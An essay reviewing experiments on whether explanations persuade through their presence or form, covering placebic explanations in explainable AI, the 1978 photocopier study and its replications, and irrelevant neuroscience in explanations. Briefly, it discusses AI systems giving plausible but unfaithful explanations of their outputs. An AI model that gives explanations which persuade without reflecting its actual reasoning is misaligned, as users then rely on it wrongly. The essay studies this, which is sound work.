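# Do explanations persuade by their presence or form rather than their content?

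## The claim and how it can be tested

An explanation is a statement offered as the reason for a request, claim, recommendation or decision. Doctors give explanations to patients, banks give them to rejected borrowers, and computer scientists in the field of explainable AI try to build software that explains its outputs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes the field's working hypothesis that users will understand more transparent systems better and therefore trust them.

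A long-standing argument holds that people accept a request or a piece of advice more readily because a reason comes with it, more or less whatever the reason is. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer, "You should replace this filter, because it needs replacing." The second half of the sentence only repeats the first. Psychologists call such a reason placebic, by analogy with a placebo, because it has the form of a reason but gives the listener no new information. If customers still agree more often than when the mechanic only says "You should replace this filter", then some of the persuasion comes from the form alone. The argument goes back to an experiment at a photocopier that Ellen Langer and two colleagues published in 1978.

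### Three ways to move a person

Suppose a bank's software advises a loan officer to refuse an application and displays the line "Debts exceed 60% of income." The officer refuses the loan. That line could have influenced her decision in at least three ways.

She may have read the line as a report of how the software reached its output. This is the interpretive role of an explanation, and it lets her check the system. If she knows the debt figure is out of date, she knows the recommendation relies on a bad number. Or she may have read the line as evidence about the applicant, which makes it an argument on the merits, since heavy debt is relevant to whether someone will repay even if the software never considered it. Or she may have given the advice more credit simply because it came with a reason or an exact percentage, which is persuasion by presence or form.

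Miller makes a related distinction between explanation and justification. A justification gives reasons to think a decision is good, but need not describe how it was made. Miller also points out that designers and users may want different things from an explanation. A designer who wants users to trust a system might prefer an explanation that convinces them, even if it is less likely to be true, while the users want to know what actually happened.

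A finding such as "explanations raised agreement" settles little, because a single explanation can affect people in several ways at once. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) is a typical case. Its participants worked with a system for Bayesian optimisation, a method of finding good settings by trial, and filled in a trust questionnaire with and without explanations. Trust scores rose with every format of explanation. With rule-based explanations, for example, the average total rose from 56.4 to 59.9. These results are consistent with participants having understood the optimiser, having seen good grounds for its suggestions, or having liked being given something to read.

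### The three-condition design

To isolate presence, an experiment needs a third group. One group gets the request or advice with no explanation, another gets it with a placebic explanation, and another gets it with an informative one. Write N, P and I for the share of people who accept in each group. Then:

- presence effect = P − N
- content effect = I − P

The two add up to I − N, and that sum is all that a comparison of "explanation" with "no explanation" can measure.

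Suppose acceptance rates are 50% with no explanation, 62% with a placebic one and 70% with an informative one. The presence effect is then 12 percentage points and the content effect is 8. An experiment without the placebic group would show only the total rise of 20 points. That total would be the same if the placebic rate were 50%, which would mean no presence effect, or 70%, which would mean no content effect.

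An explanation's overall effect can even be negative. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that act on explicit beliefs and goals, full explanations lowered trust compared with none, and the authors speculate that the explanations were too long or too complex. This result does not rule out a presence effect, because the presence of a reason may have raised trust while its length or complexity lowered it more. The study cannot separate these effects because it had no group that received placebic explanations.

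In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue that researchers often test new explanations in a flawed way, by comparing them with no explanation. They expect almost any explanation to please users more than none, unless it is obviously false. Their own experiment, with a chess tutor, compared informative explanations with placebic ones. After a wrong move, the program recommended the best move. The placebic group then read "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew from the recommendation. The informative group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once.

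The same researchers ran the full design again in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), with 189 people who had to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security benefits. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic text was "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The informative text explained that the person's long lifespan makes it worth filing later for larger monthly payments. Participants practised on ten scenarios and then took a test on ten more without help. Their average error on the test was 2.87 years with no explanation, 3.05 with placebic explanations and 2.52 with informative ones. The content effect was a reduction of about half a year, and the presence effect was close to nothing. The informative group's advantage over the group without explanations was not statistically significant for error, but it was for the bonus money that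 participants earned. An experiment that compared only these two groups, and only on error, would therefore have shown no clear benefit.

The results for satisfaction were different. The placebic and informative groups were equally satisfied with the program that advised them, so content had no detectable effect on that rating. The researchers did not ask the group without explanations these questions, so the effect of presence on that rating cannot be calculated. All three groups did rate the practice session, and the placebic group was no more satisfied with it than the group without explanations, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers measured learning and satisfaction, neither of which is the same as accepting advice.

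The result of such a test depends heavily on what the placebic text says. Shymanski and colleagues mostly restated facts from the instructions, and they note that tautologies or off-topic remarks might have different effects. They treat false or random explanations as a separate matter. For a married couple with short lifespans, their placebic text had two sentences and the informative text had one, so the comparison changed the form slightly as well as the content. Measuring a form effect properly requires another pair of conditions that give the same information and differ only in length, wording, tone or technical vocabulary.

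The choice of readers also matters. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) added a placebic control to a task about energy forecasts and attributed a rise in reported confidence to the presence of text. Their readers were two language models standing in for people, so the study illustrates the design but provides no evidence about people.

The three-condition design also cannot show why content has an effect. If an informative explanation is more persuasive than a placebic one, people may have learned how the system reasoned, or they may have learned something about the question itself. To distinguish between the two, researchers need to know whether the explanation accurately described the system's reasoning.

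### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and they think high plausibility with low faithfulness may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who consults software that predicts reoffending and wrongly assumes that its explanation gives the real reasons for the prediction.

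They also describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to show what mattered to its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the meaningful words more convincing, so they accept the right answers more often and make better decisions. Because the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answer, better decisions do not show that an explanation helped users understand the system's reasoning. Asking people whether an explanation is faithful to that reasoning does not settle the question either, because anyone able to judge would already understand the system and not need the explanation. On this argument, human ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems.

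Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, and that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

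An unfaithful explanation can still be informative, though, because a rationale the system invented may contain excellent evidence about the question. A perfectly faithful one, such as "The system chose this option because it scored highest," may tell the user nothing. People who follow advice that comes with an unfaithful but plausible explanation may therefore be responding to its arguments, so an experimenter would still need a placebic control to show that the mere presence of an explanation persuades.

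*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) had already distinguished faithful explanations from convincing ones. It describes two strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy tries to match the underlying model as closely as the type of explanation, such as a decision tree or a list of rules, allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts simplification as persuasive. For example, a researcher might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep and then cut everything below the tenth level so that a person can follow it. That cut is persuasive, though it may well be sensible. A persuasive explanation can still carry plenty of information, so the term covers much more than placebic explanations.

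Herman worries about what happens when human ratings decide which explanation methods succeed. Users tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, then beyond some point explanations will earn higher ratings by matching them, even as they describe the model less accurately. Publication makes this worse because other researchers copy the highly rated methods that get published, perhaps without knowing which feature earned the rating. Herman proposes building the descriptive explanation first, checking it against the model by calculation, and only then adapting it for readers. This is a position paper with no experiment, so it gives a reason for caution about ratings but does not measure how large the bias is in practice.

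### Trust, reliance and wrong advice

A second problem with ratings is that what people say about a system can differ from what they do with its advice. Trust is an attitude. The standard definition, repeated in *LLM or Human?* (2026), is roughly the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on AI advice and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people relied on the advice appropriately.

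*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) studied software for planning nurses' shifts. Four participants said that explanations made them more willing to act on the software's advice, and eye tracking confirmed that participants spent time looking at the explanations, but the number of suggestions they accepted did not change. The authors connect this engagement with placebic explanations, but they could not test that idea because they only compared versions with and without explanations. People can also rely more on a source they trust less. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of the social barriers to asking an expert.

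Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to reject it. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, and a single acceptance rate cannot show whether people do both. To see why, suppose the advice in the invented experiment is correct in 80% of cases, and each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects wrong advice decides correctly.

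| Invented figures | All advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Placebic | 62% | 62% | 62% | 57.2% |
| Informative | 70% | 80% | 30% | 78% |

In the first column, the presence of an explanation had a larger effect than its content, 12 points against 8. The next two columns show that only the content helped people tell right advice from wrong. The placebic explanation raised acceptance of both equally, whereas the informative one, compared with the placebic one, raised acceptance of right advice by 18 points and cut acceptance of wrong advice by 32. The placebic group still made more correct decisions than the group without explanations, because its members agreed more often with a system that was usually right. If the system had usually been wrong, the same presence effect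 would have lowered their accuracy.

Something like this may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (95% confidence interval: no change to 33%). Their effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the authors warn against reading the gain as evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

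Even separate rates of agreement with right and wrong advice leave some ambiguity, because a person who agrees with the advice may have already reached the same answer without it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide first, then see the advice and have a chance to revise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains how to score cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. If the person was right and the advice wrong, switching counts as overreliance and keeping the first answer counts as correct self-reliance. If the person was wrong and the advice right, switching counts as correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first answer counts as a failure to use it. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) used a looser standard, agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice, and concluded that explanations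 had rarely produced appropriate reliance and that many studies had found they made it worse.

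## The photocopier experiment and its replications

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports how 120 adults, 68 men and 52 women, responded when an experimenter asked to use a copying machine before them. The experimenter sat at a table within sight of the machine, in the library of the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, and walked over as each person was about to put in the money.

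The basic request was "Excuse me, I have 5 (or 20) pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Some people heard only this. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", a placebic reason, since people ask for a copier in order to make copies. The rest heard the request with "because I'm in a rush", which told them something new. Researchers borrowed this three-condition design decades later to study software.

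The researchers also sorted the requests by how much they inconvenienced the other person. A favour counted as small if the person at the machine had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if the person had fewer. For someone with ten pages to copy, letting a five-page job go first would be a small favour, and letting a 20-page job go first would be a large one.

| Favour | Request only | Placebic reason | Real reason | Presence effect | Content effect |
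|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (15 people) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) | 33 points | under 1 point |
| Large | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) | 0 points | 18 points |
| Both together | 37.5% (40) | 50% (40) | 62.5% (40) | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |

The percentages show the share of people who let the experimenter go first. For small favours, an empty reason raised agreement almost as much as a real one. For large favours, an empty reason made no difference, while a real one raised agreement by 18 points.

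### The script hypothesis

Langer and colleagues had predicted this reversal. They theorized that people handle much of social life by following scripts, which are habitual responses learned in similar situations. They wrote the script for requests as "Favor X + Reason Y → Comply". A person following this script notices that a reason was given but does not examine it, so a placebic reason should work as well as a real one, and both should work better than a bare request. But a person who takes in the information should treat the placebic request like the bare one, because the two convey the same facts.

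The researchers expected people to start thinking once agreeing took real effort, or when a message had an unfamiliar structure. So for requests that take real effort, the script hypothesis predicts no presence effect and a positive content effect. The 1978 theory therefore gives no reason to expect an empty explanation to sway someone making a decision with something at stake, such as a loan officer considering a large loan.

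The researchers used "mindless" to mean failing to attend to relevant details of the situation. They did not claim to have shown that subjects' minds were blank, and allowed that subjects may have been thinking about something else. Agreement rates cannot establish whether subjects were mindless in this sense, because a person can notice that a reason is empty and agree anyway. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Generalization and truth* (2009), suggested that the placebic request was so self-absorbed that people may have granted a small favour out of pity, bemusement or reluctance to argue with an idiot. He also pointed out that the bare request was shorter than the other two. The presence effect in this experiment therefore includes any effect of just saying more. The words "have to" may also have suggested an obligation, in which case the placebic reason was not quite empty.

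A ceiling effect could also explain why the experiment found no content effect with small favours. Fourteen of the 15 people in the placebic group agreed, so a real reason could have raised the rate by at most 7 percentage points. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of detecting a content effect there, even if one existed.

The same paper contains two experiments by mail. In the first, the researchers sent a pointless five-question survey to 40 Manhattan physicians and to 40 people picked at random from the telephone directory. One question was whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable. The cover letter either requested or demanded a reply and was either signed or unsigned. The researchers guessed that signed requests and unsigned demands would look most like ordinary mail. Among the physicians, 55% returned the survey when the letter fitted that pattern and 32% when it did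 not. Among the other recipients, 20% returned it when the letter fitted the pattern and 37% when it did not. The researchers concluded that people in different positions are used to different kinds of letter.

Before the second mail experiment, the researchers checked what kind of memo secretaries were used to receiving. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten secretaries who got an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who got a signed request or a demand. That difference is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

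The mail experiments tested form, through phrasing and signature. No version of the letters gave a reason, so these experiments can't help estimate the effect of a reason's presence.

### How much the numbers can support

The 33-point presence effect for small favours is a difference of five people, 14 out of 15 compared with 9 out of 15. Its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the study with new people, is about 14 points. Researchers usually want an effect to be at least twice its standard error, and this one is about 2.3 times as large, but that rule of thumb is unreliable with such small groups. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the customary limit of 0.05. This means that if the placebic reason had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8 times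 in 100.

For small favours, Langer and colleagues compared the bare request with the real and empty reasons combined, and the difference was significant. This fairly tests a theory that treats the two kinds of reason as interchangeable, but it does not measure the effect of an empty reason separately. For large favours, they compared the real reason with the other two groups combined, and the difference fell short of significance, so the evidence that people start weighing reasons when the favour is larger is also weak. The researchers reported their overall test of the three wordings as significant at the 5% level, but their F value, 3.02 with 2 and 108 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.053. The discrepancy is too small to matter much, but it shows that the result was borderline.

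The claim that empty reasons work in general has to be based on the pooled figures. The pooled presence effect is 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 11 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −9 to 34 points. That range includes no effect, a modest negative effect and a very large positive one.

The experiment is too small to show that the presence effect depends on the size of the favour, although the percentages look as if it does. This matters because a defender can answer that the theory predicted an effect only for small favours. That claim requires the presence effect to be larger for small favours than for large ones. The effect was 33 points for small favours and zero for large ones, but the standard error of the difference is 19 points, so this difference too is less than twice its standard error.

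The procedure raises further doubts because one of the two experimenters knew the hypotheses. He ran half of the sessions, and a woman who did not know them ran the other half. People agreed more often when the woman asked. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the wording depended on who was asking, but with 120 people spread over two experimenters, three wordings and two favour sizes, they could easily have missed such a difference.

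The researchers also had only partial control over favour size. They chose whether to ask for 5 pages or 20, but the category also depended on how many pages the other person had brought, which the experimenter learned by counting copies after the person had answered. People with long jobs were more likely to end up in the small-favour groups. Liberman noted that the library's users were presumably a mixture of students, faculty and administrative staff, who may have had different amounts to copy and different pressures on their time. This makes it harder to say that the inconvenience of a larger favour removed the placebic reason's effect, though the comparison between a placebic reason and no reason within each favour size still holds because the researchers assigned the wording at random.

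### Attempts to repeat it

Valerie Folkes ran four similar studies, published as *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985). In the first, with 82 people, experimenters asked to go ahead of others at copying machines and gave one of two informative reasons. Fewer people let them go first when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick". Folkes called not wanting to wait a controllable reason, since the person asking could have chosen to wait. If people responded only to the presence of a reason, the two should have worked equally well.

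Her next two studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared controllable reasons with the requests from 1978. People again agreed less often when the reason was controllable, and neither study reproduced the original pattern. In the fourth study, Folkes gave 69 undergraduates instructions meant to make them think harder about the requests, and concluded from their pattern of agreement that they had processed them in depth. She took the four studies together as evidence that people do think about requests.

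Folkes's results are better evidence that a reason's content matters than that its presence doesn't. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, pooled the conditions in which her experimenters gave a reason and calculated an effect of d = −0.03. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The average would be near zero if good reasons helped and selfish ones put people off. This result counts against the claim that any reason will do, but it does not measure the effect of a truly empty reason.

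Langer, Chanowitz and Blank replied in the same journal that nothing in Folkes's results would lead them to change their position that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. This position is consistent with the 1978 paper, where effort and unfamiliarity already limited mindlessness. It also makes the theory hard to refute, because a failed replication can count against it only if researchers say beforehand that people should be mindless in that situation. Langer, Chanowitz and Blank partly acknowledged this in their reply when they described specifying those conditions as part of the larger task.

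The best support for the original finding came in 2009, when Scott Key and colleagues repeated the experiment with students they had sent to make copies. Heino and colleagues, who in 2018 knew of no other published direct replication, give the effects as d = 0.67 for a placebic reason over none and d = 0.69 for a real reason over none. By those figures, giving a reason had a substantial effect, and its content added almost nothing. But Key's team excluded 34 of their 163 participants, and that many exclusions can change a result considerably. There seems to be no preregistered replication, in which researchers commit publicly to their predictions and analysis before collecting data.

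Key's team also measured personality, according to *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), a blog post about the study. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, gave way as often as everyone else, although earlier research had found them more resistant to persuasion. This counts slightly against the idea that people agree because they are not thinking, though people who enjoy long deliberation may not deliberate in the few seconds that a stranger's request allows. People who closely monitor their own social behaviour gave way less often than others. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected such people to avoid a scene.

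Two looser replications found smaller effects, again by Heino and colleagues' calculations. In Pollock, Smith, Knowles and Bruce's 1998 study of a sales technique, reasons of either kind raised agreement to small requests by d = 0.43, or by 0.22 excluding one extra group that heard a further form of persuasion. In Slugoski's 1995 study, the effect was 0.15 for requests seen as small and 0.21 for those seen as large. The script hypothesis predicts that reasons in general help most with small requests, but Slugoski's effect was slightly larger for large ones.

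### "Because" by text message

Heino and colleagues then tested the idea in a physical activity trial in Finland, where vocational students, about 18 years old on average, were asked to wear a motion sensor for a week. Many students forget such devices or leave them off, which spoils the data. Of 375 students, 280 accepted a daily text message as a reminder. The researchers randomly assigned them to get either a plain reminder each morning or the same reminder with a reason at the front, such as "Because your participation is precious" or "Because the data you gather is highly valued". They put "because" near the start so that it would show in the phone's preview even if the student never opened the message.

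The reasons made no detectable difference. Students who received them wore the sensor for an average of 4,550 minutes over the week, compared with 4,480 for students who received plain reminders. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 262 minutes less to 402 minutes more. The researchers had decided to treat any effect smaller than d = 0.3 as equivalent to none, and their tests ruled out anything larger. They had expected an effect about twice that size, partly because of Key's replication.

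The trial has its own weaknesses. The researchers registered it three months after recruitment began, though before they had any data. When the first wave of students showed no difference, they dropped their plan to test a third message and recruited a second wave for the same comparison. Such a decision makes ordinary p-values unreliable, so they relied mainly on Bayesian analysis, which is less affected. They also found no difference between students who got texts and those who had declined them, but the students had chosen whether to get texts. About 75% of the students who answered a follow-up questionnaire said they had read the message on at least four mornings.

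The trial's larger limitation as a test of the photocopier result is that it had no placebic group, since even "Because your participation is precious" has some content, though it is vague and flattering. The total effect was close to zero, so the presence of a reason could have had a sizeable effect only if the content had put students off by about as much. The students had also agreed to wear the sensor before the first text arrived, and wearing one from morning to night is a much bigger favour than waiting for someone to copy five pages.

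The researchers distinguished a naive claim, that reasons increase compliance, from a weak one, that reasons increase it only when the favour seems small. They found no support for the naive claim and said their trial could not test the weak one. Even so, they thought there was reason to call the study of "because" a degenerating research programme. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used that phrase for theories that are adjusted to fit awkward results and no longer predict new ones.

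### How the result became a rule

The naive claim is the one that spread. Kahneman repeated it in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), a revised version of his Nobel lecture on intuitive judgement and the slower reasoning that sometimes corrects it. He used the experiment to show how superficial people's responses can be, writing that people rejected unqualified requests but accepted almost any statement with "the general form of an explanation".

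In his Language Log post, Liberman checked Kahneman's claim against the published table. People agreed to 37.5% of the bare requests overall, and to 60% when the favour was small. They agreed to half of the placebic requests overall, but to only 24% when the favour was large. The size of the favour mattered much more than the wording, since people agreed to about 83% of small favours and about 30% of large ones. In Liberman's view, Kahneman had treated a difference between groups in how often people agreed as if it described what everyone does.

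One reader of the post defended Kahneman by arguing that his passage was about moments when people are not monitoring their own thinking, so only the small favours were relevant. That is a reasonable reading, but even for small favours, most people who heard no reason said yes.

Popular books on persuasion went further. Heino and colleagues cite a 2009 edition of *Influence*, by Cialdini, Goldstein and Martin, which credits the word "because" with a "unique motivational influence". The 1978 experiment cannot support a claim about the word itself, since both groups that heard a reason also heard "because".

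*MINDLESS BEHAVIOR*, a chapter of the handbook *Artful Persuasion*, begins by claiming that people make most of their decisions with little thought, and offers the five-page request as a demonstration. It describes the subjects as students queuing for the copier, and Kahneman likewise says the experimenter tried to cut in line. The original 1978 paper describes the subjects only as adults, and the study excluded people if there was already a line at the copier when the experimenter arrived. Pushing into a queue would have imposed on everyone in it, whereas this request delayed one person by the time it takes to copy 5 or 20 pages.

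## Irrelevant neuroscience and imagined causes

Letting a stranger use a copier takes a minute or two and doesn't require believing anything. Other experiments have asked people to judge whether an explanation is good. The best known is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), in which people read descriptions of 18 well-established psychological findings, each with an explanation, and rated the explanation from −3 to +3.

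One finding was the "curse of knowledge," in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when only 50% do. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Half the explanations of each kind also contained a remark about the brain. For this finding, the remark was that brain scans trace the curse to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge.

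A circular explanation is placebic, so the difference in ratings between good and circular explanations is an effect of content. The brain remark tests the effect of form. It is irrelevant mainly because it restates the description in neuroscience terms, as *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out. Some part of the brain must be active when people think about what they know, and naming it does not explain why they misjudge others. Readers do learn where the activity occurs, but that has no bearing on the question. Every group read some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of having an explanation at all.

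Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 laypeople, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. The brain remark raised the laypeople's and students' ratings of circular explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of them, and it lowered their ratings of good explanations. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) gives the original study's average ratings as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones.

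The comparison between groups is less certain than the main result. The student group was small, and each student read explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each layperson and expert read only one kind.

### Length, prestige and hidden circularity

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, noticed a flaw in the original wording. In the plain circular version, a restatement of the finding came right after the word "because", which made the circularity easy to see. In the neuroscience version, a remark about the frontal lobe came after "because", and the restatement followed in a separate sentence. The remark may therefore have hidden the circularity, which would explain why adding neuroscience helped only the circular explanations. The remark also made the explanation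 longer.

They moved the irrelevant sentence to the end without changing the rest of the explanation. They then ran four experiments with a total of 385 students, and in later ones replaced the brain sentence with one from another science. For a finding about mentally rotating objects, the brain sentence was about activity in the parietal and occipital lobes. The social science sentence was that the perception of complex objects depends on how industrialised a society is. The "hard science" sentence was about a gene. The table gives differences in average rating on a seven-point scale.

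| Experiment | Students | Good over circular | Brain over no added sentence | Brain over social science | Brain over hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 0.70 | 0.88 | not tested | not tested |
| 2 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | not tested |
| 3 | 96 | 0.79 | not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 108 | 0.54 | not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain improved ratings slightly more than replacing a circular explanation with a good one did in the first experiment, and a little over half as much in the second. In both experiments, the sentence helped good and circular explanations about equally, unlike in the original study.

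Length alone can't explain these results, because the social science sentences were about as long as the brain sentences but raised ratings less. Their increase of 0.18 points over no added sentence was not statistically significant. However, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested 322 people and found that longer explanations and explanations with neuroscience each received higher ratings, independently of one another.

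The prestige of neuroscience seems to explain little of its persuasive effect. The students admired the natural sciences more than the social sciences, but hard science sentences beat social science ones by only 0.20 points in the third experiment and not at all in the fourth. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues concluded that people regard the brain as the engine of the mind and so treat any mention of it as explanatory.

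If they are right, the effect is less superficial than the phrase "seductive allure" suggests. The brain does produce mental life, and a reader who knows this may give too much credit to a sentence that mentions the right kind of cause without saying how it works. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues allow that relevance could count as part of an argument's quality. The added sentence still doesn't answer the question, so it is fair to call this a form effect. But the effect depends on the sentence's subject, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any words in the position of a reason will persuade.

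People also distinguished good explanations, which gave a mechanism, from circular ones, which did not, and the gap in their ratings was about the same whichever sentence came at the end. In the later experiments, students who did better on at least some tests of logical reasoning were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones, but they were no less swayed by the brain sentence. This suggests that readers can judge the logic of an explanation correctly and still give it extra credit for the neuroscience.

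Irrelevant neuroscience can change which explanation people choose. In a study described in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people who compared a good explanation with a bad one generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience.

### How well the effect has held up

Other laboratories have mostly found the effect with laypeople. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five replications with 797 people, using only the bad explanations. Neuroscience raised the average rating in all five, by 0.16 to 0.45 points, and four of the differences were significant. Combining these results with the original data gave an estimate of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people,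 which found a mild effect among laypeople.

Väth and colleagues' own results are less consistent. For years, one of them had used the curse of knowledge item in a lecture to biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen, and each student rated one explanation from −2 to +2. Across 887 students, adding the brain remark lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. Results varied so much from year to year that the preference for the good explanation without neuroscience became clear only after about 400 students had responded.

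A preregistered online follow-up tested all 18 findings on 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The brain remark raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the benefit shrank as expertise rose. Good explanations again got higher ratings than bad ones, but the gap was small (0.89 versus 0.20), and some experts gave the highest ratings to explanations that merely repeated the result. Ratings varied about as much among the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment with only one or two texts could easily give a misleading answer in either direction.

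### Explanations from one science down

In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) proposed that people like reductive explanations in general, meaning explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. They ranked the sciences from social science at the top down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. They explained each finding either entirely within its own science or with a sentence from the next science down. For physics findings, that sentence mentioned smaller particles or more fundamental forces. Each finding's explanations differed in length by no more than four words, which ruled out length as the reason for preferring one.

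Among 259 online workers and undergraduates, reductive explanations averaged 1.26 on the scale from −3 to +3 and the others 1.04. Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, so the content effect was more than five times the size of the form effect. Most of the form effect came from the online workers' ratings of bad explanations, which rose from 0.52 to 0.99 with reductive information. Their ratings of good explanations rose only from 1.71 to 1.80.

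One of their texts shows how hard it is to write an irrelevant sentence. Male anole lizards bob their heads at females, but also at other males. The good explanation is that they see other males as rivals and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad explanation mentions only mating. The reductive sentence, the same in both versions, links aggressive behaviour to testosterone and other hormones. Experts confirmed that the bad explanations explained nothing, but here the added sentence mentions aggression, which the bad explanation leaves out. Some readers may have inferred the right answer from it.

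The evidence for a general preference for reductive explanations is also weak. When each science was analysed separately, only psychology with added neuroscience showed a significant benefit. The effects in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience were in the same direction but not significant, and in social science the reductive explanations scored lower. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, failed to reproduce the effect in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time.

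This leaves the disagreement with Fernandez-Duque and colleagues partly open. Their hard science sentences often jumped from psychology straight to genes or mathematics, so people might still prefer explanations that go exactly one step down. But the case that they prefer this for any step other than the one from psychology to the brain is now weak.

### Pictures of brains

A separate claim was that brain images persuade people. In an experiment McCabe and Castel published in 2008, people read a BBC news article titled "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a picture of a brain. They then rated, on a scale from 1 to 4, how much they agreed with the conclusion that brain imaging can work as a lie detector. The picture raised agreement by 0.26 points.

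Michael and colleagues wanted to build on this finding but could not reproduce it, so they repeated the experiment ten times with 1,971 people. Half of the experiments used a version of the article in which experts criticised the claims, because the original effect had been larger with that version. When they pooled their results with the original data, the picture's effect shrank to 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14).

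In the first experiment by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, adding a brain image and a caption to the brain sentence raised ratings by a further 0.05 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Both teams added the picture to text that already discussed the brain, and Michael and colleagues suggest that the words may have persuaded readers before the picture could. However, a commentary carried by KNKX (2013), a public radio station in the United States, noted that Schweitzer and colleagues did find an effect under some conditions, perhaps when the image is prominent and people have little other information.

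Even if brain images do make claims more persuasive, that would not necessarily be irrational. Farah and Hook (2013) argue in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* that people should find brain images more persuasive if the images convey more information.

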